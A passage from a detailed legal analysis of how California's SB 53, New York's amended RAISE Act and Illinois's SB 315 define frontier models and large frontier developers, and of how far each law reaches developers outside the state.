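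Anthropic supported the narrower bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29.

### What counts toward 10^26

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), first limits the kind of model covered. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a system that only forecasts the weather is not covered, however much compute it uses.

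A model meets the compute threshold if its training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." Counting integer operations prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic, which some chips do faster.

Because the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications," later training can turn a model into a frontier model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer then trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25 operations to make the next version, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the new version is a frontier model.

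The result is probably different if the developer makes two models from the original, one for coding and one for conversation, and trains each with 2 × 10^25 further operations. It has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in all, but only 9 × 10^25 went into each model. The definition concerns the compute used to train a particular model, so the natural reading is that neither crosses the threshold.

SB 53 does not resolve most of the counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. It has no rule for crashed runs, failed experiments or the compute used to write artificial training data. The word "include" suggests that legislators did not mean their list to be complete, which helps the case for a higher count. But the list contains only kinds of training, so it gives little support for counting the compute a model uses to answer customers.

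### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

A person becomes a frontier developer on starting to train a frontier model, if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The definition does not require release, so a company that keeps its model entirely in-house is still a frontier developer.

A developer's intended compute counts from the start of a run. A developer that begins a planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations on March 1 is a frontier developer from that day, even though the model may not be finished for months. If it plans 8 × 10^25 operations and later decides to extend the run to 1.2 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it changes the plan. If it then abandons the larger run after 2 × 10^25 operations, it probably stops being a frontier developer, assuming it has no other frontier model, because it hasn't used enough compute and no longer intends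 to. Outsiders could seldom establish any of this without seeing the company's internal plans.

Finishing a frontier model has a more lasting effect because "has trained" has no time limit. A laboratory that trained one frontier model in 2025 and only small models afterward is still a frontier developer. Most of the duties concern frontier models, so it would have little to do, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents involving its 2025 model.

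The definition counts the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use. This wording matters most to companies that modify somebody else's model.

It could also matter within a corporate group. If one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the finished model is above the threshold, but neither company has itself used 10^26 operations. The law combines affiliates' revenue but has no matching rule for their compute, so on a literal reading neither subsidiary is a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, because SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the arrangement would look like the evasion that Ball and Ramakrishnan expected regulators to recognize.

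### Applying the revenue test

The revenue that counts is the group's total for the preceding calendar year. Take a group that trained a frontier model in 2025 and had revenue of $400 million that year, $900 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027:

| Year | Revenue that counts | Status during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $400 million, from 2025 | Frontier developer, but not large |
| 2027 | $900 million, from 2026 | Large frontier developer |
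| 2028 | $450 million, from 2027 | Frontier developer, but not large |

The group passes $500 million during 2026 but has only the lighter duties until January 1, 2027, even though it has earned almost $900 million by late December. The delay gives a growing company time to prepare, which it needs because SB 53 has no grace period after January 1. But a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to several billion in a year also keeps the lighter duties until the year ends.

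The law measures revenue by calendar year, so companies whose accounting year ends in June have to recalculate theirs. The revenue threshold does not rise with inflation, whereas SB 1047's dollar amounts would have.

SB 53 does not define gross revenue. The term usually means income from sales before subtracting costs, which would exclude money from investors, but some cases are uncertain. If customers pay $600 million for a developer's model through a cloud company that keeps 20%, the developer's revenue could be the $600 million customers paid or the $480 million it received. Sales between affiliates are also uncertain. If a developer and its affiliates report $590 million between them, but $120 million of that came from selling to one another, only $470 million came from outside the group. Accountants normally leave internal sales out of a group's consolidated revenue, but SB 53 requires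 only that the companies "collectively" had the revenue and does not specify how to add it up.

The phrase "together with its affiliates" also covers companies linked only through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in sales counts as large if a manufacturer with $2 billion in sales controls it, even through a holding company. The affiliate rule stops a group from avoiding the revenue test by putting its AI developer into a small subsidiary.

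SB 53 does not define control either. Its affiliate wording closely resembles the definition in federal securities rules, which treat control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. A court might borrow that meaning, in which case an investor with less than half of the shares could still have control through a contract or board seats. If a developer has $200 million in revenue and a 30% investor has $2 billion, whether the developer meets the revenue test depends on how much power the investor has over it.

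The wording of the revenue test allows two readings when a company buys a developer. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in March 2027. If the test counts the developer's present affiliates, the developer becomes large on the day of the purchase. If it counts only the affiliates the developer had in 2026, the developer becomes large in January 2028. The first reading better fits the aim of placing heavier duties on developers that can afford them.

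The law refers to annual gross revenue without limiting it to revenue from AI or from California, so a carmaker's sales in Germany count in full if the carmaker or an affiliate trains a frontier model. They count even if the AI business loses money or has no customers.

### No territorial clause

Neither of SB 53's definitions of a developer mentions a place of business, a customer in the state or the location of a model. The phrase "transacts business" appears once in the law, but it does not affect which developers are covered. It is in the part on whistleblowers, where it helps determine the county where an employee may ask a court for an injunction.

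California's legislators had already limited an earlier law on disclosing training data to systems made publicly available to Californians. SB 53's official digest summarizes that law, but SB 53 itself has no comparable limit.

Lawyers sometimes add the condition that a developer does business in California, which is not one of SB 53's tests. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) addresses its advice to a company that "does business in California and develops foundation models," a sensible description of the firm's likely clients.

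SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government body, or to the extent that federal law preempts it. A defense contract would therefore not by itself free a developer from the parts of the law that don't conflict with it.

### Duties at each level

The law divides the duties as follows:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must also |
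|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish basic facts, including contact details, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the part played by outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, review it every year, and explain material changes within 30 days |
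| Use of models inside the company | No separate duty | Send summaries of risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Make no such claims about following their own framework |
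| Employees who handle safety risks | Refrain from retaliating against them for protected disclosures, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates |

Smaller frontier developers do not face the law's civil penalties, but an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. A court can award attorney's fees if the employee wins.

The whistleblower provisions also cover more models than the rest of the law. They protect employees who reveal catastrophic dangers from the developer's foundation models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. An employee at a frontier developer could therefore be legally protected for warning about a smaller model, even though the company had no duty to publish a report on it.

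The framework duty partly regulates the company as a whole. Large developers must describe their internal governance, how they use models inside the company and how they protect unreleased model weights. But the cybersecurity item applies only to weights, so it would not cover Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a stolen algorithm.

SB 53 also keeps a difficulty they thought a company-based law could avoid: deciding when a model is new or different enough to need another report. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A smaller one has to make the same judgment for its transparency reports but doesn't have to publish its method.

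### The yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions. The aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. The department can recommend a different measure as well as a different threshold, much as Bommasani and colleagues advised. For example, it could propose adding a capability test or replacing revenue with research spending.

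The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how complicated the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These factors closely match the practical tests in the working group's report. The department must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and follow any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

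These factors can conflict. Training compute is easier to predict than the results of a capability test, but harder for outsiders to check. Revenue is easy to determine for a public company, whose accounts anyone can read, but harder for a private one. The law does not rank the factors, so the department must decide how much weight to give each.

The department's list does not include the definitions of "affiliate," "foundation model" or "deploy." The department could still suggest explaining how to calculate revenue, since revenue is part of the definition of a large frontier developer, but it does not have to propose a meaning for "control." The review also does not replace the report on dangerous developers with fewer resources that the July text would have required from the Attorney General. The instructions to the department on definitions direct it to focus on well-resourced companies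 at the frontier.

On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions until June 1, 2026. Anyone could respond, and the department reserved the right to publish the responses with the senders' names.

The department's recommendations have no legal force. It reports them to the legislature, which must pass a bill that the governor signs to change the law. This lets elected legislators decide who must obey the law, but it is slow for a field in which a measure can become outdated within a year. A California bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, so the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million will stay in place through 2027 unless legislators use the faster procedure for urgent bills, which requires a two-thirds vote.

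## 2025 and 2026: New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's was still revising SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which included a cost test and a rule for distilled models. The vote was 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to the party totals in Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB: The RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that repealed the entire text and adopted California's definitions.

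### The act as signed in December 2025

As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The definition also included any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

Only the final training run counted toward the compute cost, so experiments and failed runs added nothing. The developer had to value that run at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training started. The act did not define "final training run," which could have mattered to developers that use a lot of reinforcement learning. If the original run cost $85 million and the reinforcement learning $30 million, the model would have met the test only if the two stages together counted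 as the final training run, for a total of $115 million.

The definition of distillation was fairly narrow. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities." In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. The definition therefore left out a model trained by reinforcement learning while the larger model graded its attempts, a model as large as the one it learned from, and a model that turned out much weaker. It also left out a model distilled from another distilled model, because the larger model had to have passed the 10^26 and $100 million tests itself.

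The 100-billion-parameter student described earlier used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in its own training. At Foley & Lardner's 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, that training would cost about $12 million, more than twice the rule's $5 million minimum. The student would have been a frontier model if its abilities came close to its teacher's. Generating the training text with the teacher, which would perhaps have cost another $16 million, probably would not have counted toward the minimum because it was not part of the student's final training run.

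### Large developers and small distillers

The duties applied only to a "large developer," meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

Suppose a laboratory spends $6 million distilling a frontier model into a student about as capable as its teacher, and has spent $30 million on training compute in all. The student cost more than $5 million, so it is a frontier model, but the laboratory is not a large developer because $30 million is well short of $100 million. On a close reading, only spending on frontier models counted, so if the other $24 million went into ordinary models, the laboratory's total is $6 million. It would have to make 17 such distilled models, for $102 million, before it had any duties.

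A company that trained a frontier model from scratch always met the spending test, because the act defined such a model as one that cost more than $100 million. The test therefore mattered only for companies that made all their frontier models by distillation, most of which it excluded. The distillation rule would have mattered more to companies that the act already covered. If a large developer had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then sold a smaller version distilled for $10 million, it would have needed a safety protocol and safeguards for both.

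The act contains no findings and gives no reason for the distillation rule. The sponsors' announcement of the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), says the act as a whole requires "the largest AI developers" to prepare for severe risks. The rule covered a student model only if it matched its teacher's abilities, which suggests that the rule was meant to cover models that could be about as dangerous as a frontier model but had taken too little compute to meet the main test.

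Few companies were likely to fall under the rule at first. Mowshowitz, who supported the act, asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many distilled models already met the description, and the answer was that there were probably none. Its forecast was that about six American companies besides the leading laboratories would be making distillations costing more than $5 million by 2029, starting with Cohere. Even if that forecast had come true, the act would have imposed nothing on those companies unless they had also spent more than $100 million on frontier models.

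An earlier draft, which the New York State Senate also publishes, put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer instead. Under that draft, a distilled model counted as a frontier model no matter how little it cost. One commenter on Mowshowitz's article worried about a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models and then let an intern distill one of Meta's largest models for a couple hundred dollars. The draft probably would not have covered the fund, since the intern's model cost far less than $5 million and the specialized models were not frontier models. But a large developer that distilled the same model just as cheaply would have needed a safety protocol for the result. Moving the $5 million figure removed that requirement.

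The Chamber of Progress, one of the industry groups that later opposed SB 53, called the act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups." Mowshowitz replied that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. The spending test supports him, at least for any startup that had spent less than $100 million on training. Another of his commenters made a better criticism, that a run of 10^26 operations costing $99 million would fall outside the act and that cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay below the spending threshold. SB 1047's cost test had the same weakness.

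### The March 2026 amendment

When the law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarized the newly signed act in December, it gave the $100 million and $5 million tests but added that Hochul had reportedly agreed with legislators to replace them with a revenue test. The Assembly passed the amending bill, S8828, on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

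The original act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) gives as March 19. On paper, the cost tests and the distillation rule were therefore in force for eight days, until the amendment postponed the whole article to January 1, 2027. The repeal of the old text takes effect that same day, so the old tests will not return.

Summaries written before the amendment can mislead readers. DLA Piper's was accurate in December 2025 but describes a test that has since been repealed. The current law, section 1420 of the General Business Law, appears in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). It contains no cost figure and does not mention distillation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, checked on November 14, 2026, has the same definitions.

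The change helped some developers and brought in others:

| Developer | December 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $120 million; group revenue of $50 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $80 million after prices fall; group revenue of $3 billion | No duties | Full duties |
| Spends $120 million distilling frontier models, none above 10^26 operations; group revenue of $900 million | Full duties | No duties |
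| Distills one frontier model for $6 million, and has spent $30 million in all | No duties | No duties |

The amended RAISE Act's revenue test imposes full duties on rich companies that train a frontier model cheaply, which had none under the old text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the test as narrowing the group of large developers, which is right for companies that only distill and for startups with little revenue, but not for these rich companies. The amendment also created a lower tier, like California's, for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

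### Other changes in section 1420

The old text applied to any "artificial intelligence model" that met the tests, so it could have covered a very large system built only to forecast the weather. The new text covers only foundation models. It also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26-operation threshold, which the old text did not address.

The new definition covers developers earlier because, like California's, it includes a person who has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model. The old one required that a person "has trained" such a model, and the main duties began before deployment.

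The amendment loosened the rules in one respect for models used only inside the company. "Deploy" used to include a developer's own use of its model, apart from uses such as training and evaluation, so a company would have needed a safety protocol before using the model for, say, its own accounting. Now a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, and giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. Large frontier developers must still send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

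The amendment also removed a rule under which a company that acquired full intellectual property rights to a frontier model became its large developer if the seller kept none of those rights. The new definition covers only those who trained the model or started to. If a laboratory sells its only frontier model to a software company that has never trained one, the laboratory remains a frontier developer. The buyer becomes one only if it trains the model further and enough compute counts as its own. If the software company buys the whole laboratory instead, the two become affiliates and the law adds their revenues together.

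Section 1420 also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert," which makes it harder to avoid the compute test by dividing up the work. The state could argue that the two sister companies in the earlier example, which train one model between them, are a single person and that their compute should be combined.

The duties and fines are lighter than in the original act. The ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm is gone, and the maximum fines have fallen from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Those fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers still have reporting duties, but the article sets no fine for neglecting them and gives private parties no right to sue. To act against a smaller developer for neglecting those duties, the attorney general would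 need a basis in some other law.

### Sections 1425 and 1426: New York models and exempt institutions

Section 1425 limits the article to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The original act had the same clause in section 1424, and the amendment moved it without changing the wording.

The clause applies to each model separately, so a developer may have duties for some of its frontier models and not for others. Suppose a Texas company has two frontier models. Customers across the country, including in New York, use one. The company trained the other in Texas and runs it there for its own engineers. The article applies to the model with New York customers, so the company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new version and report any critical safety incident involving the model. The article does not apply to the internal model,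 however powerful, unless it is partly developed or operated in New York.

The three verbs cover different links to New York. A model trained on chips in Texas could still be "developed" partly in New York if researchers in Manhattan designed its training. It could be "deployed" there if New Yorkers can use it, or "operating" there if a data center in Buffalo runs it. The words "in part" suggest that a fairly small connection is enough, but the article sets no minimum number of users, employees or servers. It is harder to say how these words apply to foreign developers, which depends on jurisdiction as well as the text.

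Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research on AI models. The original exemption covered accredited colleges and universities anywhere, so those outside New York have lost it. The change would affect them only if they trained a frontier model with a link to New York.

The exemption covers only the university, so a company that trains a frontier model with a New York university does not share it. A university that trained a frontier model to sell as a commercial service would probably lose the exemption, because the sale is not academic research.

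The amendment added an exemption for the consortium behind Empire AI and a related institute. Empire AI is a $500 million public-private project to give researchers in the state more computing power, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). The exemption has no "academic research" condition, so it covers whatever the consortium itself does with AI models. It does not mention companies that work with the consortium.

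### Section 1428: filing before operating

Section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the state's costs. Smaller frontier developers do not have to file. California has no equivalent filing requirement.

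Because the ban includes developing a model, a company may have to file before it has anything to sell. Suppose a group with $2 billion in revenue plans to start training its first frontier model at a New York site in March 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer when training starts and needs a statement on file from that moment, so in practice it has to submit one in advance.

The statement must give the developer's name, any other names it does business under, its principal address, its New York offices and three contacts. It must also disclose owners, and which ones depends on whether the developer or its ultimate parent is private or publicly traded. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of at least 50%.

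If a private laboratory's founder owns 30% of it, its cloud supplier owns 14%, and an investment fund sold its 6% stake two years ago, the statement must name all three. If the laboratory were listed on a stock exchange, the statement would name none of them.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or any of the reported information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. A company may be missing from the list because it is not large, has no frontier model in New York, or failed to file when it should have.

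The statements do not have to include training compute or revenue, the two figures that determine whether a company has to file. The state office that receives them can ask for more information, so it could add both figures to the form. But a company that decides it is not large will not file. This is a particular problem when the company's status depends on whether a rich investor controls it, because the office gets the ownership list that could help answer that question only if the company files. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about this kind of self-assessment.

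The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's revenue. The office can also collect any unpaid share of its costs. Section 1428 allows these penalties "in addition to any other penalty," and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large frontier developer fails to transmit a required document. A missing disclosure statement appears to qualify, so the attorney general's fine would be the more serious threat.

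In a drafting slip that could cause disputes, the penalty clause refers to a person who operates a "large frontier model," a term that section 1420 does not define. The term most likely means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Although the clause says "any person," it appears not to cover a cloud company that only runs someone else's model, because it penalizes operating without a disclosure "as required by this section," and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

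The section also does not specify how to divide the state's costs. Developers pay "pro rata shares," which could mean equal shares or shares based on something like revenue. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers filed, equal shares would be $500,000 each. With four filers, each would pay $1 million, so companies that register have a financial reason to point out those that don't.

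### The registration portal

The amendment created an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the act, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported when Hochul signed the amendment. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced in September 2026 that the state would begin directing large developers to register in November, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026).

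DIGIT opened the portal on November 10, and large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The unit will bring cases against large frontier developers, while DIGIT handles registration, incident reports and the daily fines.

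The reports on the portal use only the term "large frontier developers" for the companies that must register, so a company has to apply section 1420 to its own compute and revenue to see whether it is covered. As under SB 53, a group may be unsure whether to count sales between its subsidiaries or whether a 30% investor controls it.

DIGIT has more power to resolve such doubts than California's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the definitions. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill authorizes the office to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed." That could plausibly include a rule on how to calculate gross revenue or what counts as operating a model in New York. A regulation lowering the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations would be much harder to justify, because the legislature set it at 10^26 in the statute.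 DIGIT can suggest such changes in the annual reports it must publish from January 1, 2028.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. By then, New York had adopted California's definitions. The General Assembly's text of the bill uses the same compute and revenue tests, and likewise counts later training and affiliates' revenue. It has no cost test and no separate rule for distilled models.

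The Illinois law has no territorial clause like New York's section 1425. Only its filing requirement is limited to models in the state, so the Texas company's internal model, which has no link to Illinois, would not trigger that requirement. But the incident-reporting duty has no such limit. Read literally, it would require the company to report to Illinois a critical safety incident involving that model.

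A court might hesitate to apply the law that far. The company could argue that a state legislature normally regulates what happens in its own state. Illinois could answer that its legislators put an in-state condition on filing but not on the other duties, which suggests the omission was deliberate. They also had New York's broader clause as a model.

Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year after the rest of its law, so a developer's revenue can fall below the threshold before they apply. Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $700 million in 2026 and $450 million in 2027. During 2027 it counts as a large developer in all three states and needs a safety framework in California and New York. By the time Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, it is no longer large, so it doesn't need a framework or an audit there unless its revenue recovers.

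### The three laws compared

New York and Illinois use California's compute and revenue thresholds, so a company that meets them in one state will usually meet them in all three. The main difference in coverage is the in-state test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts New York's in-state clause with California's SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
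|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Distilled model below 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model; the original act covered some | Not a frontier model |
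| In-state link in the text | None | The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None for the law as a whole; the filing duty concerns models in Illinois |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | Not required | Required before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Required before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
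| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

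## Developers outside the state and offshore subsidiaries

A developer with no office in California, New York or Illinois can still meet the compute and revenue tests. Whether a state can enforce its law against that developer depends on whether the statute applies, whether a court in the state has jurisdiction over the company, and whether the state can collect a fine. Often only some of these conditions are met. For example, a foreign laboratory might repeatedly violate New York's law and never pay a fine, while a company clearly within a California court's jurisdiction might have no obligations under SB 53.

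### New York's in-state clause in four cases

Section 1425 limits New York's law to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Suppose a laboratory in Seoul has trained a frontier model and sells access to it over the internet. All its servers are in South Korea, but 4,000 of its subscribers live in New York. By selling to them, the laboratory deploys the model in New York, so the law applies to the model.

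Suppose the laboratory posts the model's weights on a server in Germany, free to anyone, and a student in Albany downloads them. Posting weights is also deployment, but there is some doubt about where that deployment happens. The laboratory could argue that it deployed the model in Germany, where the server is. New York could answer that the laboratory made the model available wherever people can download it, which fits the words "in part" better. The state could also point out that the model is operating in New York once the student runs it in Albany. A license that prohibited use in New York would help the laboratory against the first argument but not the second.

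In the third case, a New York bank runs a foreign laboratory's model on servers in Buffalo, so the model is operating in the state. The bank hasn't trained a model, so it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. The laboratory is a frontier developer, and the law applies to its model even if the laboratory doesn't know the bank is using it.

New York's law does not apply to a model that a laboratory trains abroad and people use only abroad. This is true even if a German drug company runs the model in Munich and emails the results to Manhattan, because only the results are in New York.

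Because section 1425 describes the model and not the developer, a third party can bring a laboratory under the law, possibly long after release. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in February 2027 only to customers in Germany, and in June one of them moves its copy to a data center in Buffalo. The laboratory did not need a New York transparency report in February. From June, it must report critical safety incidents involving the model and, if it is a large frontier developer, have a safety framework that covers the model. It would need a transparency report only when it next deployed a substantially modified version with a link to New York.

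Once a model has that link, the duties also cover what happens outside the state. If the model from Seoul causes a critical safety incident in Osaka, the laboratory must report it to New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

The filing duty is narrower. Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement if the developer itself develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The bank's servers alone would not require the foreign laboratory to file, but supplying the model to the bank probably would.

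A laboratory does not deploy a model by giving a New York firm access to it mainly for evaluation. But if the firm runs the weights on its own machines in the state, the model may be operating there.

### California's presumption against regulating conduct elsewhere

SB 53 has no clause like section 1425, so its words alone would cover every frontier developer in the world. California courts usually read statutes more narrowly. In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corporation* (2011), the Supreme Court of California presumed that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern "occurrences outside the state" unless that intention was clearly expressed or could reasonably be inferred from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

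Three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona had sued Oracle, a software company then based in California, for unpaid overtime. Between 2001 and 2004 they had worked 20, 74 and 110 days in California. The court held that California's overtime law applied to the full days and weeks they had worked in the state, wherever they lived. But they could not use California's unfair competition law to claim overtime for work in other states. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay them overtime, but only the failure to pay was unlawful, and the agreed facts did not show that it happened in California.

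To apply this reasoning to SB 53, a court has to identify the conduct that breaks the law and decide where it took place. A developer breaks SB 53 by, for example, releasing a frontier model without a transparency report or failing to report an incident to the state. The law does not prohibit training a model, in California or anywhere else. If a Texas company sells its model to Californians without publishing a report, the release takes place partly in California, and the presumption does little to protect the company. If the Seoul laboratory sells its model only in Asia, the only connection to California is that an office there has not received the laboratory's documents, so the presumption would probably protect it.

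A harder case is a company with its headquarters in San Francisco that trains in Texas and sells only abroad. The company would rely on *Sullivan*, where a decision made at headquarters was not enough for California law to apply. But the state has a better argument than the instructors in that case had, because the staff in San Francisco are the people who should have written and published the report.

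California's attorney general could argue that SB 53's purpose calls for a wider reading. The California Legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems, and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens Californians wherever its developer is. The law also directs courts to interpret it liberally. This argument is good for foreign developers that serve Californians but weak for those that don't, since legislators said nothing about conduct elsewhere. Illinois courts apply a similar presumption, which should limit the Illinois law much as it limits California's.

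### Laws that require a company to do business in California

California's legislators have written an in-state link into other laws. SB 253, a 2023 law that makes companies with revenue above $1 billion disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, covers only companies that do business in California. The California Air Resources Board's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), the text of the rules under that law, define the phrase in detail. Greenberg Traurig's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations* gives the minimum sales figure for 2025. The differences from SB 53 are considerable:

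| | SB 253 and its rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to California | A transaction in the state for gain, plus either a California home or state sales above $757,070 | None in the text |
| Company formed outside the United States | Not covered | Covered if it meets the other tests |
| Revenue that counts | The company's own, using the lower of its two previous fiscal years | The whole group's, for the preceding calendar year |
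| Sales between companies in a group | Excluded if the companies file taxes as a combined group | Not specified |
| Control of another company | Generally more than 50% of ownership, votes, or shared owners, directors or officers | Not defined |
| Company whose only business in the state is paying employees, including remote ones | Not covered | No exemption |

A Texas company with $2 billion in revenue and $600,000 in California sales would therefore have no duties under SB 253, but SB 53's text would cover the company if it trained a frontier model.

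The California Consumer Privacy Act also applies only to companies that do business in the state. One of its tests uses revenue, and California's attorney general has rejected counting only revenue from California or its residents, according to the National Law Review. That supports the literal reading of SB 53, under which revenue from anywhere in the world counts.

For conduct outside California, the presumption requires a clearer sign of legislative intent than the phrase's absence from SB 53. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court of California reasoned somewhat as though an omission meant that legislators wanted to cover everyone, noting that they know how to exempt nonresidents when they want to. But it was discussing work that nonresidents did inside California, so its reasoning supports applying SB 53 to what outsiders do in the state.

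### When a state court has power over the developer

Even if a statute applies, a court cannot fine a company unless it has personal jurisdiction, or legal power, over that company. Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) explains that the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires an out-of-state defendant to have sufficient "minimum contacts" with the state.

The courts of a company's home state can hear any claim against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California courts can hear claims against both, wherever the disputed conduct took place. Courts in other states can hear a claim only if the company deliberately acted in the state or directed its activity there, and the claim arises from or relates to that activity.

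The US Supreme Court explained the second requirement in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). It held that Ford could be sued in Montana and Minnesota over car accidents there, even though it had first sold the cars elsewhere, because it advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. A developer that sells a model to Californians is in much the same position if California sues it over that model. If California instead sues over a different model that the developer uses only in Texas, the connection between the lawsuit and the developer's California business is weaker.

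The first requirement is harder to apply online, where a company can serve a whole country without choosing any state. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, considered this problem in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin, a Californian, had bought athletic wear from a website on his phone. Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online stores for merchants, processed the payment. Briskin accused Shopify of secretly installing tracking files on his phone and selling profiles built from the data.

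Shopify admitted that it could tell the phone was in California. The majority held that this and the claim that Shopify sold the data were enough, even though Shopify treated Californians like everyone else. The court overruled its earlier decisions requiring "differential targeting," meaning that a company had to single out the state in some way. Judge Callahan dissented because she did not think Shopify had aimed its conduct at California.

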